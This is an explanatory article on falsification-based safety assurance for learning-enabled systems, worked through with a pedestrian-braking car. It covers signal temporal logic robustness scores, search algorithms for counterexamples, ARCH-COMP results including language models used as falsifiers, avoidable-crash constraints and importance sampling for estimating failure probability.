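# Falsification-based safety assurance for learning-enabled systems

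## Learning-enabled systems and the problem of showing that they are safe

A learning-enabled system is a machine whose safety depends on at least one part that engineers trained on data instead of programming by hand. Examples include automated vehicles, some aircraft functions and some medical devices. The trained part is a learning-enabled component, often a neural network that finds objects in camera images. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) use this term in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report on aerospace systems.

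Safety assurance means justifying a claim that a learning-enabled system will cause harm very rarely or never. Engineers can collect results that agree with the claim, such as a long record of test drives without a collision. They can also try to disprove it through falsification, which is a deliberate search for counterexamples. A counterexample is a concrete case in which a stated safety requirement, or an assumption behind it, fails.

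*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study from the US National Academies, treats risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when that risk is below the level society tolerates in the setting. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Requirements follow from hazards, and each one states what the system must bring about or prevent in the world around it. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, users) for which the makers intend the system. A safety case combines these in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

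### A car that brakes for pedestrians

One example of a learning-enabled system is a car that drives through a city at 50 km/h and brakes automatically for people on the road. A neural network, the pedestrian detector, draws a box around each person in each camera image. A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next and estimates where each person is and how they are moving, and a brake controller computes the braking force from those tracks. Only the detector is trained; engineers wrote the tracker and the controller in the conventional way. The hazard is a collision with a pedestrian, and the requirement is that the car always stay more than 0.5 m from any pedestrian. Formally, d(t) > 0.5 m for every time t in the drive, where d(t) is the distance to the nearest pedestrian.

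The car can meet this requirement only under certain conditions. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 m each second. If the brakes slow it at roughly 8 m/s², as in hard braking on a dry road, it stops in v²/2a, or about 12 m. If the detector, tracker and brakes together take half a second to respond, the car travels another 7 m before it starts to slow. With the 0.5 m margin, the pedestrian has to be in view at nearly 20 m, or about 27 m on a wet road, where the car slows at 5 m/s². At this speed, no software can meet the requirement for a child who steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead. The car also fails the requirement if someone walks up to it while it is stationary and leans on the bonnet.

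The claim that the car is safe therefore rests on safety assumptions, which are statements about the system, its environment or its tests that must be true for the claim to hold. Here, engineers assume that pedestrians come into view at 20 m or more, that the tyres grip, and that the detector does not miss the same person in many consecutive images. If they tested the car in a simulator, they also assume that the simulated pedestrians resemble real ones closely enough for the detector to respond to both in the same way. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, finding and stating assumptions about the environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the whole engineering effort.

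### How engineers assure conventional software

Civil aviation has the best-developed practice, which Goodloe of NASA describes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Engineers start with requirements and a hazard analysis and refine both into a functional specification, which fixes the output that the software must give for each input. Formally, if a condition ψ holds at the start and the system S runs, then S ends in a state where a condition φ holds. Goodloe calls a specification "actionable" when engineers can refine the requirements this far. The specification also defines undesired behaviour as anything that conflicts with φ.

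Developers then trace each step of the design back to the requirements and the hazard analysis. Testers run the code against the requirements and measure how much of it their tests exercised. For the most critical aircraft software, the guideline DO-178C calls for modified condition/decision coverage, which means that the tests use every entry and exit point of the program and produce every possible outcome of each decision and of each condition within a decision. Strict coding rules, such as a ban on recursion, keep the program simple enough to make this practical. The brake controller fits this process well because a reviewer can find the line that compares the distance to a pedestrian with the stopping distance, name the requirement it serves, and ask for a test on either side of the threshold.

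Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing the finished product would take too long to show that it is safe enough. Commercial aircraft need a catastrophic failure rate no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. After n hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information, the odds of another n hours without one are about even. Evidence for 10⁻⁹ would therefore take around 10⁹ hours of testing, or 115,000 years, and testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. For self-driving cars, they begin with a target of one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the present American rate. They convert this to around 10⁻⁷ per hour, though their assumed speed of 30 mph gives 3 × 10⁻⁸. They suspect that the public will want cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would require a failure rate about as low as that for aircraft, or lower.

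Aviation reaches this level of assurance because engineers understand how the software works well enough to be confident, before testing, that it has no faults. If they are 95% confident, a conservative Bayesian calculation lets them expect about 10n more hours without failure after n failure-free hours. A manufacturer that needs confidence only for the first year of a small fleet, say 10⁵ hours, can therefore get it from 10⁴ hours of failure-free testing, and each year of service without failure then supports confidence in the next.

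### When training data take the place of a specification

The difficulty of showing that a trained component is safe begins with defining its requirements in terms of its inputs. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) consider a rule that any driver understands, that the component shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane. The component receives images of 900 by 256 pixels in three colour channels. To specify which images show a vehicle in the same lane, an engineer would have to cover every type and colour of vehicle, every curve of the road, fresh and worn lane paint, and all lighting conditions. According to Mozumder and colleagues, no existing specification method can do this. "A pedestrian 15 m ahead" is no easier to specify, because coats, umbrellas and prams change how pedestrians look.

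According to the National Academies, the training data are the specification of a learned component, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples gets a response between their labels, but nothing guarantees that the component will behave this way.

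Tracing is no more effective, because the detector's behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights that were adjusted together in training, and an engineer cannot match any one of them to a requirement. The National Academies consider it impossible to inspect the internals of a large network for errors or for gaps in what its training covered, so expert review also loses most of its value.

Researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks by counting the neurons that a set of tests activates. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes this as a variant of statement coverage and acknowledges that tests of a network's internal structure can give signs of systematic errors. Goodloe argues that full coverage is easy to reach and means little, because a network's code has hardly any interesting branching. He seems right about the pedestrian detector,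 since a batch of daylight photographs might well activate every neuron without including anyone in a dark coat at dusk.

Even ordinary testing is weaker for the detector than for the brake controller, because a test needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether an output is correct. The brake controller's specification provides one, but for the detector somebody has to label each picture. Testers usually run the network on labelled pictures held back from training, so the result is a statistic about its performance on similar pictures.

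Some learning-enabled systems, however, can be verified against a specification. Goodloe points to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Engineers know how to build such a system by conventional means, so they can write an actionable specification and check a network against it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) goes further for networks with a limited set of inputs. The method runs through every input, compares each output with a formal ground truth and corrects every discrepancy. This is full requirements-based verification. Checking every input is infeasible for camera images because, with 256 levels per colour channel, the number of possible images in the lane example has more than 1.6 million digits. Mathematical proof also does not yet scale to perception networks of realistic size.

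### The gap that the National Academies measured

The National Academies study covers physical systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. It compares the 97.0% accuracy of the best computer-vision algorithm on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, with a common baseline error rate of 10⁻⁹ for safety-critical systems, which corresponds to 99.9999999% accuracy. The committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap by themselves. The gap is partly cultural. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich explains that machine-learning researchers have generally worked on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where an error could mean hitting a pedestrian.

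The comparison is rough. The 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper on sorting images into categories, so it is a poor guide to current networks and does not measure pedestrian detection. The units also differ, since the accuracy score counts errors per image and targets like 10⁻⁹ usually count failures per hour of operation. A single error need not lead to an accident. Suppose that the detector misses a pedestrian in 3% of images, and that braking is dangerously delayed only after five misses in a row. If the misses were independent, five in a row would have a probability of 0.03⁵, or about 2 in 100 million. They are surely not independent, because successive images of the same person look almost alike. The true probability lies somewhere between 2 in 100 million and 3 in 100, and it cannot be determined from the accuracy score alone.

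Still, the committee's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures, and its remedy is mostly system design. Radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) can back up the camera, and the car can slow down when a component reports high uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby also favour such safeguards, but they point out a limit that applies to the pedestrian example. Conventional software can keep a drone inside a fixed block of airspace because an ordinary navigation system supplies the drone's position, but a safeguard for the car needs the positions of the pedestrians. It must either get them from another trained network, which nobody knows how to assure, or rely on simpler sensing and brake crudely, perhaps too often for anyone to accept.

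The committee also wanted researchers to look beyond the accuracy of isolated models. The National Academies distinguish learner-centric evaluation, which assesses the model, from application-centric evaluation, which assesses the integrated system in the environment where it will operate. They judge that methods for application-centric evaluation barely exist.

### Refuting assumptions, and getting from the model to the car

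Many designs include a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. The National Academies note that the detector's validity depends on the training data varying in every important way in which something new might differ, and that nobody can verify this assumption before deployment. This finding bears on falsification, although the committee does not draw the connection. No number of passed tests can prove the assumption, but one counterexample can refute it, such as a person on an unfamiliar kind of scooter whom the detector passes as ordinary traffic. A tester can look for such a case before the car goes on sale.

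Assurance could instead try to refute safety assumptions rather than gather evidence that agrees with them. One attraction is that refutation can start from a partial specification. Mozumder and colleagues deliberately made their lane rule narrower and more lenient than the Virginia law on following too closely, so that any violation of the rule also violates the law. This let them find incorrect driving without having to define correct driving. The 0.5 m requirement has the same advantage, since a simulator supplies the distance between car and pedestrian without any definition of what a pedestrian looks like. However, if a search finds no violations, the car may be safe or the search may have been too weak to find them.

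The other question is how test results for a model become evidence about the whole system. Results for the detector alone are model-level evidence, whereas a system-level claim is about harm or hazard for the entire car in its operational design domain. Inferring one from the other can be badly wrong. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the radar registered her 5.6 seconds before impact, as a vehicle. The lidar classification then alternated between "vehicle" and "other", changed to "bicycle", to "unknown", and back to "bicycle" with 1.2 seconds left. Because the label kept changing, the tracker never established a trajectory for her. The sensors would still have done well on a test of whether they registered an object. Bloomfield and Rushby call that car's method of combining its sensors particularly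 poor and say that better methods are now in use, but that nobody knows how to assure those either.

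## How a search for failures works

To search for counterexamples, an engineer writes the requirement as a formula and decides which features of the environment a program may vary. The program simulates the car in one such environment, scores how close the run came to violating the requirement, and uses the scores so far to choose the next environment. It repeats these steps until a run violates the requirement or it reaches its limit on the number of simulations.

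*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem as a contest between the system and an adversary, which is the search algorithm. The adversary chooses a disturbance trajectory x, a list of everything the environment does to the system over time, such as the movements of other road users, the weather and sensor noise. The simulator turns x into a record of the run, f(x). The task is to find an x for which f(x) violates the requirement. Most tools treat the system as a black box. They supply x and read f(x) without looking at a network's weights, so they can test networks that are too large to analyse from the inside.

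A search for failures only works if a finite run can violate the requirement. A finite run can violate "the car never comes within 0.5 m of a pedestrian" but not "the car eventually reaches its destination", because a car that has not arrived yet might still do so. A finite run can violate the second requirement once a deadline is added.

For the pedestrian example, an engineer might let the program vary the distance at which a person steps off the kerb, their walking speed, the colour of their coat, the height of the sun and the grip of the road, each within a fixed range. Describing a movement that changes over time takes more numbers. For instance, the program could set the person's speed at seven moments, and the simulator could interpolate between them. Each test is then a list of numbers, and the search is limited to values within the permitted ranges. The choice of parameters and ranges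 is also a safety assumption, because the search cannot find a failure caused by an umbrella if no parameter controls umbrellas.

### Turning the requirement into a score

Engineers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, as in d > 0.5, where d is the car's distance from the nearest pedestrian. "Not", "and" and "or" combine these statements, and three temporal operators specify when they must hold. "Always", written G[a,b], means that a statement holds at every moment between a and b seconds. "Eventually", written F[a,b], means that it holds at some moment in that window, and "until" means that one statement holds up to the moment when another becomes true. For a simulated drive of 20 seconds, the car's requirement is G[0,20](d > 0.5).

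A plain verdict of true or false gives the search nothing to work with. A run in which the car stops 5 m short of the pedestrian and a run in which it stops 0.6 m short both pass, although the second came much closer to failing. Signal temporal logic therefore has a second reading, in which each formula yields a robustness value, a number that is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when the run violates it. For d > 0.5 at a single moment, the value is d(t) − 0.5. "Always" takes the smallest value in its window, so the value of the whole run is

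ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 0.5).

Suppose that in one run the car's closest distance to the pedestrian is 0.8 m. The robustness value ρ is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, so the run passes with 30 cm to spare. In another run the closest distance is 0.3 m, so ρ is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the program has found a counterexample. Finding counterexamples is therefore a minimisation problem. The program looks for the test with the lowest ρ and can stop as soon as ρ falls below zero.

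The other operators follow similar rules. "Eventually" takes the largest value in its window, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. An engineer can use these rules to revise the requirement so that a run doesn't fail because someone leans on the bonnet of the stationary car. The new requirement is that the distance exceeds 0.5 m whenever the car moves faster than 0.1 m/s. "If A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so the value at each moment is the larger of 0.1 − v and d − 0.5, where v is the car's speed. When the car is stationary and the person is touching it, the two values are +0.1 and −0.5. The larger is +0.1, so the run passes. If the car passes the person at 10 m/s with a gap of 0.3 m, the values are −9.9 and −0.2. The larger is −0.2, so the run fails.

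Only the worst moment of the run affects this score, so many changes to a test leave it unchanged, and it can change direction abruptly when a different moment becomes the worst. The repaired requirement also compares metres with metres per second. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large numerical values can dominate the result, and that rescaling them requires knowing their ranges, which an engineer may not. Every collision scores −0.5 because the distance falls to zero, whether the car touches the pedestrian at walking pace or hits them at 50 km/h. An engineer who wants the score to reflect severity has to add impact speed to the formula.

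### Choosing the next test

The simplest method draws tests at random. This works when failures are common but is impractical when they are rare, because it doesn't use the results of earlier tests to choose later ones.

Simulated annealing does learn from the score. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, set out a standard version:

1. Draw a test x at random from the permitted box, simulate it and compute ρ(x). If the value is negative, report x and stop.
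2. Change x slightly to get a new test x′. Simulate it and compute ρ(x′). If the value is negative, report x′ and stop.
3. Compute Δ = ρ(x′) − ρ(x). If Δ is negative, x′ came closer to a failure, so continue from x′. If not, continue from x′ anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), and otherwise stay at x. T is a positive number called the temperature.
4. Lower T a little and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, return to step 1 with a fresh random test, until the budget runs out.

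Suppose the current run has a value of +0.3 and the changed test gives +0.5, so Δ = 0.2. At a temperature of 0.2, the program moves to the safer test with probability e⁻¹, or 37%. At a temperature of 0.02, the probability is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Accepting safer tests early in the search lets the program move away from a test that no small change can make more dangerous. For example, a pedestrian in a bright coat may come closest to the car when stepping out at 22 m, while the real failures involve a dark coat at dusk. A program that accepted only more dangerous tests would stay with the bright coat. Annealing's weakness is that it needs many simulations, because it compares each new test with just one earlier test and doesn't use the others.

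Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results of all the tests so far. The model predicts the score of any untried test and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then simulates a test whose predicted score is either low or very uncertain. This can save many simulations, so it suits simulators that need minutes or hours per run. But the usual models assume that similar tests have similar scores, and they become unreliable when a test consists of more than a few dozen numbers or when a small change to the test changes the score abruptly.

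The cross-entropy method draws tests from a probability distribution and updates that distribution after each round. The program might draw 100 tests, keep the ten with the lowest scores, fit a new distribution to those ten, and draw the next 100 from it. After several rounds, most draws land near failures, and engineers can use the final distribution to estimate how probable failure is. However, a distribution with a single peak tends to settle on one kind of failure. If dark coats and low sun both make the detector fail, the method may find only one of these problems.

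All these methods choose the whole disturbance trajectory before the run begins. If a pedestrian has five possible movements at each of 20 moments, there are 5²⁰ trajectories, or about 95 trillion. In an overview of the field, the Stanford AI Lab identifies this growth in the number of trajectories as a main drawback of such methods, along with the fact that they ignore the state of the simulated scene. Tree search builds the trajectory one step at a time. A rapidly-exploring random tree starts from the opening scene and keeps adding disturbances that lead to situations it has not yet visited. Researchers used it to find failures of an adaptive cruise control system in which the car ahead moved in complicated ways that ordinary sampling would rarely produce. The method requires access to the state of the scene, and in its usual form it must also be able to restart the simulator from the middle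 of a run.

Monte Carlo tree search starts every run from the beginning, records which early choices led to good results, and spends more of its runs on those branches. In 2015 Ritchie Lee and colleagues used it to test a prototype of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Their method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely failure rather than just any failure. The failure was a near mid-air collision, which Corso and colleagues define as two aircraft being within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. In one of the cost functions Corso and colleagues describe, a run that avoids the failure gets its ordinary safety score, and a run that fails gets a better score the more probable its disturbances are. The search therefore continues after the first failure and moves towards failures that pilots could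 plausibly encounter.

According to the Stanford AI Lab, Lee and colleagues had no access to the simulator's state and could control it only through a seed, the number from which a computer generates a sequence of random numbers. The seed fixes chance events such as sensor noise, so the same seeds always reproduce the same encounter. By choosing seeds step by step, the search could return to a promising encounter and continue it differently. Simulated annealing would do badly here because it relies on small changes, and neighbouring seeds produce unrelated events. This arrangement lets a manufacturer have a system tested without revealing how it works.

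Reinforcement learning trains a second network as an adversary. The network observes the scene and chooses the next disturbance, and training rewards it for failures. It can handle a continuous range of movements by many road users, where a tree would have too many branches. However, it needs many runs to learn from, and it learns slowly if the reward comes only at the end of a run. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a new tool, CRLFal, that avoids this delay. At each step, it calculates how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation and gives the reward immediately.

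### Why trained controllers are harder to search

Engineers developed many of these methods on systems with conventional controllers, and the methods often perform worse when the controller is a neural network. One reason is that running the network can take up most of the search time. Shi and colleagues ran PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, on a simulated car whose neural network steers it along a road. In 50 attempts to find a failure, the tool spent 409 of its 519 seconds running the network.

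Their own tool, Synthify, replaces the network with a cheap imitation. For the steering task the imitation is one line of arithmetic:

steering = 0.207 × heading angle − 0.313 × distance from the centre line − 0.272.

Synthify adjusts the three numbers until the formula steers much as the network does, then runs simulated annealing on the car with the formula in control. When it finds a violation, it repeats the test with the real network. If the network passes, Synthify corrects the formula slightly and continues. It also splits a compound requirement into parts and usually picks at random which part to try to violate next. This matters because PSY-TaLiRo, when set to search for violations of limits on both heading and distance from the centre line, found only heading violations.

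Shi and colleagues compared the tools on eight simulated systems, including a pendulum, a quadcopter and platoons of four and eight cars. They gave each tool 50 attempts per system and repeated the experiment ten times. Synthify found a violation in every attempt. PSY-TaLiRo found one in 54.5% of attempts on average, and found none for the pendulum, a lane-keeping system or the eight-car platoon. On the five systems where both tools succeeded, Synthify took 2.6 seconds per violation and PSY-TaLiRo took 33.2. Synthify's violations covered 83.9% of the parts of the requirements, compared with 35.3% for PSY-TaLiRo's.

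When Shi and colleagues removed the imitation and the correction step, Synthify's success rate fell from 100% to 51.7%, even though it still had 50 attempts. Speed alone doesn't obviously explain the drop, because a slower tool with the same number of attempts should just take longer. Perhaps a linear formula gives scores that change more evenly from test to test, so annealing can follow them down to a failure that the real network happens to share.

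The size of the advantage may not carry over to other systems. From a collection of 15 systems, Shi and colleagues left out the seven that had never violated a requirement in earlier experiments, so the eight they used were all known to fail. The networks had between 440 and 1,200 neurons and took at most 18 numbers as input. The pedestrian detector takes whole images, and no short linear formula will approximate it. An engineer could still replace it during the search with a simple model of when it misses people, then confirm each failure with the real detector.

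The other reason is the shape of the score. *RQ2*, the results page of a benchmark project, covers nine systems, including a parking assistant, a wind turbine and an engine's fuel control, with both conventional and neural controllers. The researchers ran four search algorithms on each system, 30 times per algorithm, with up to 300 simulations per run. They suggest neural controllers produce behaviour with more local minima and more abrupt changes. A search can get stuck at a local minimum, which is a test that scores closer to failure than all its neighbours but is not itself a failure.

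The results for fuel control show how much a search's success depends on the algorithm. For one neural controller, a search based on the Nelder–Mead method found a violation in all 30 runs. CMA-ES found one in ten runs, and simulated annealing and a fourth algorithm never did. An engineer who used only simulated annealing would have thought this controller was as safe as another neural controller for the same engine, which none of the four algorithms could falsify. On the conventional fuel controller, however, Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES did worse than the other two algorithms.

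A search can also fail because the controller is good, and the same researchers think this explains some of their results. All four algorithms always falsified the conventional controller of a water tank, and the researchers judged the neural controllers safer. For automatic parking, however, the neural controller did worse than the conventional one. Neural controllers may therefore seem harder to search partly because some of them fail less often.

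### Competition results and language models

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for software that tests and verifies physical systems under computer control, includes a contest for falsification tools. The teams agree on a set of simulated systems and requirements, run their tools on their own machines and submit the failing inputs, which an organiser checks. Because the machines differ in speed, the contest compares tools by number of simulations rather than running time. Each tool gets ten runs per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run.

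A tool called FReaK was the strongest in the 2025 contest. It learns a linear approximation of the system from simulations, calculates the set of behaviours the approximation can produce, and solves for the one closest to a violation. On a set of 21 requirements from that year, FReaK had the best result on 20, finding a counterexample in all ten runs on each. ARIsTEO had the best result on the other one, also with ten successes. All 21 requirements are therefore known to be false, and the contest measures how quickly tools find failures that exist. FReaK did not enter in 2026, when CRLFal and one other newcomer joined, so its 2025 scores are its latest.

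Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) made the comparison on those 21 requirements in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, where they tried a language model as the search algorithm. Their prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent tests, each with its score, the system's outputs, and the moment that determined the score. The model replies with the numbers for one new test, the simulator runs it, and the program adds the result to the prompt.

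One requirement is that a car with automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each test specifies seven throttle settings and three brake settings over 50 seconds, and the simulator interpolates between them. Even with full throttle throughout and no braking, the car reaches only 120.2 within that time, for a robustness value of −0.2. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards gives 119.6 and passes, although the car exceeds 120 shortly after the 20 seconds end. The failures therefore occupy a tiny part of the input space, and random sampling found none in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each. FReaK needed 4.8 simulations on average to find one. The language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, proposed a failing test on its first attempt in every run.

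Naming the inputs helps a language model find failures in fewer simulations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, with a prompt that gave only numbered inputs and scores. It needed 25.2 simulations on average and found no failure in one run out of ten. When the prompt included the formula and the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it needed 1.4 simulations on average and found a failure in every run. The names help because the model's training text describes how pressing the accelerator affects a car's speed, whereas a numerical optimiser has no information before its first simulation.

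The language model ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties, and never succeeded on four others. The table shows results for the speed limit, one gear requirement and four requirements on two systems with neural controllers, a magnetic levitator and a steam condenser. Each entry gives the number of successful runs out of ten and, after the comma, the average number of simulations in those runs. FReaK and random sampling had up to 1,500 simulations per run, but Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues limited the language model to 100 to save money, which may understate its success rate.

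| Requirement | FReaK (2025) | Language model | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays within 120 for 20 s | 10, 4.8 | 10, 1.0 | 0 |
| Car stays in first gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 10, 8.7 | 0 | 1, 923.0 |
| Neural controller settles a levitating magnet near its target | 10, 2.0 | 1, 97.0 | 10, 38.6 |
| The same, with a different tolerance | 10, 30.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural controller moves the magnet along a prescribed course | 10, 192.3 | 10, 1.0 | 0 |
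| Neural controller keeps steam pressure between 87 and 87.5 | 10, 45.1 | 0 | 0 |

The language model fails on the gear requirement because gears are whole numbers, so the score stays at a fixed level, such as 0.5, over large parts of the box. Neither the score nor common sense shows which direction to search. On the neural controllers, the model does poorly in three cases out of four, and in one of them it does worse than random sampling. Its success in the fourth case doesn't show any grasp of physics, because the smaller model also succeeded there on the first attempt in all ten runs with the bare prompt, which contained no names and no formula. Most likely, the round numbers that a language model tends to propose first happen to cause a failure.

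The language model may have seen material about these benchmarks in training, a possibility that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't discuss. The benchmarks are public, and some are more than ten years old. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) even lists hints that one team wrote for each requirement to guide its own tool. For the speed limit, the hint is to keep the throttle high and the brake low. Memory can't fully explain the model's results, since the same list gives throttle values for the gear requirement on which the model failed every time. A test on new, unpublished systems would show whether the model depends on memory.

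Language models also take longer per test. On the transmission benchmark, gpt-5-mini took 82 seconds per round, so it saves time only if each simulation is slow. Simulations of the pedestrian car may well be slow enough, because they need detailed images. A language model would probably suggest a child behind a van or a dark coat against a low sun early in the search, because people have written about such dangers. It has no such advantage in finding failures specific to one trained network, such as a coat pattern that the detector mistakes for a hedge. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with a language model proposing promising regions and a numerical method refining the tests within them.

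### Crashes that no car could have avoided

A search that minimises distance to a pedestrian will place the pedestrian one metre in front of the bumper. Critics of falsification object that such results are worthless, and Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018) agree in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*. They note that "do not crash" is trivial to falsify, because a slow car can always cut in too closely for anyone to brake in time. An engineer who receives 500 such crashes learns nothing about the controller and may overlook the one crash that a better controller would have prevented.

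One approach restricts the search to situations that a competent controller could survive. The first step is to compute a controlled invariant set, which is a set of safe situations. In each of these situations, some control action keeps the system inside the set, whatever the environment does within stated limits. Formally, for every state x in the set S there is an action u such that, for every permitted disturbance w, the next state F(x, u, w) is also in S. A controller that starts inside the set and always picks such an action never crashes, so if the controller under test starts there and crashes, the crash was avoidable.

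Chou and colleagues start their tests on the boundary of this set, where staying safe is possible but only just. For the pedestrian car on a dry road, a simple version of the boundary adds up the response distance, the braking distance and the 0.5 m margin from the earlier example. At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs

D = 0.5v + v²/16 + 0.5 metres.

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 19.5 m to stop. A test in which a pedestrian appears at 10 m is unfair because the car cannot stop in time, and one in which the pedestrian appears at 60 m is too easy. A pedestrian who appears at 21 m leaves the car 1.5 m to spare. If the camera takes ten images a second, the car travels another 1.4 m for each image in which the detector misses the pedestrian. The car still meets the requirement after one miss but violates it after two. Tests at 21 m therefore reveal small weaknesses of the detector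 that tests at 60 m would hide.

To find the disturbances that follow, Chou and colleagues swap the roles of the two sides. They compute the situations from which the other car can force a crash no matter what the controller does, and the moves that do so. If a small mistake at the boundary puts the controller in such a situation, the other car can use these moves to cause a crash. With these techniques they found failures in several classical controllers for cruise control and lane keeping, and in Comma AI's open-source driving software.

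The verdict "avoidable" is reliable only if the limits assumed for the environment are realistic. In the cruise control model of Chou and colleagues, the car in front never brakes harder than 0.97 m/s². Real drivers can brake about eight times as hard, so some situations that count as survivable in the model would not be survivable on a road. The method also requires equations of motion that are linear or piecewise linear. For more complicated systems, engineers must approximate the set of survivable situations, which can leave some situations in which they cannot tell whether a crash was avoidable.

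Whether the crash counts as avoidable also depends on when the test starts. Once the child has stepped out from behind the van 10 m ahead, a car at 50 km/h cannot stop in time. If the test starts five seconds earlier, the car could slow down on seeing the van, and by the formula above, it can stop within those 10 m from about 32 km/h. The crash then counts as avoidable if the engineer expects the car to allow for children it cannot see. The method of Chou and colleagues requires the engineer to state whether a hidden child is among the permitted disturbances. If so, driving past the van at 50 km/h is already outside the set.

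Other researchers constrain the search more loosely. Corso and colleagues report a method that penalises disturbances in which the other drivers break traffic law. This removes many absurd crashes, but a car must also be safe around drivers who break the law. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) check before each simulation that every vehicle starts on the road and has a driving task it can complete. This excludes invalid scenarios but, unlike an invariant set, does not prove that a particular crash was avoidable.

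Cavaleri and colleagues also show that a search misses avoidable crashes when the environment is too rigid. In one of their examples, an automated car avoids a collision with a vehicle that follows a fixed script. When a second automated car replaces the scripted vehicle, with the same start and destination, the two cars react to each other and collide. The same could happen with pedestrians, who may stop, hurry or step back when they see a car slow down. If a simulated pedestrian only walks at constant speed, the search cannot find a crash in which the car and the pedestrian both hesitate and then both move.

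Tests that engineers discard as unavoidable collisions can still be useful. If a simulated child steps out from behind a parked van too close for the car to stop, the collision doesn't show a fault in the detector or the brakes. But a real child would be just as badly hurt, and the remedy is to drive more slowly past parked vehicles. If the search deletes every such case, the team that sets the car's speed won't learn about the problem.

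## How likely the failures are, and whether the simulator can be trusted

A counterexample proves that the car can violate its requirement but doesn't show how often it will. Suppose a search finds two failures, each with a robustness value of −0.2. In one, the detector loses a person in a dark coat crossing at dusk. In the other, it loses a person in a mirrored costume crossing backwards with the sun exactly behind them. If the first occurs in one crossing out of a million and the second in one out of ten billion, the first contributes 10,000 times as much to the risk, even though their robustness values are equal.

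To rank them, an engineer needs the operational distribution, which gives the probability p(x) that each situation x occurs in real use. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks, and only falsification, which accepts any x with ρ(x) < 0, can do without this distribution. A search for the most likely failure, such as adaptive stress testing, looks for the failing x with the highest p(x). Estimating the failure probability means adding up the probability of all failures:

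P = ∫ 1[ρ(x) < 0] p(x) dx,

where 1[ρ(x) < 0] equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes.

The most likely failure can be a small part of the total probability of failure. For example, one failing situation may have a probability of 1 in 10 million, while a thousand others each have a probability of 1 in a billion. Together, the thousand are ten times as likely as the first, so fixing only the first would remove about 9% of the risk.

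### The cost of plain random simulation

The direct way to estimate P is to draw N situations from the operational distribution, simulate each one and divide the number of failures by N. The standard error of this estimate is √(P(1 − P)/N). As a fraction of P, when P is small, that is about

1/√(NP).

For a relative error of 10%, NP has to be 100, so the engineer needs about 100 failures. If one crossing in a million fails, this takes 100 million runs. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, needed about 30 seconds per test when they used a detailed simulator to search for failures of a system that brakes for pedestrians. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one computer 95 years.

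A violation probability of one in a million per encounter is not a demanding target. At that rate, a car that meets ten crossing pedestrians an hour would violate its requirement once every 100,000 hours. That is 100 times the 10⁻⁷ per hour that Bloomfield and Rushby take as a starting point for fatal accidents, although most violations of a 0.5 m margin would not be fatal.

### Importance sampling

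Importance sampling draws situations from a different distribution, q(x), under which failures are common, and then corrects for the exaggeration. The cross-entropy method produces such a distribution as a by-product of its search. The correction follows from multiplying and dividing by q(x) inside the integral:

P = ∫ 1[ρ(x) < 0] · (p(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx.

This is an average over situations drawn from q, in which each failure counts with the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). If q produces a situation 1,000 times as often as real traffic does, each failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate from N runs is

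P̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ) · 1[ρ(xᵢ) < 0].

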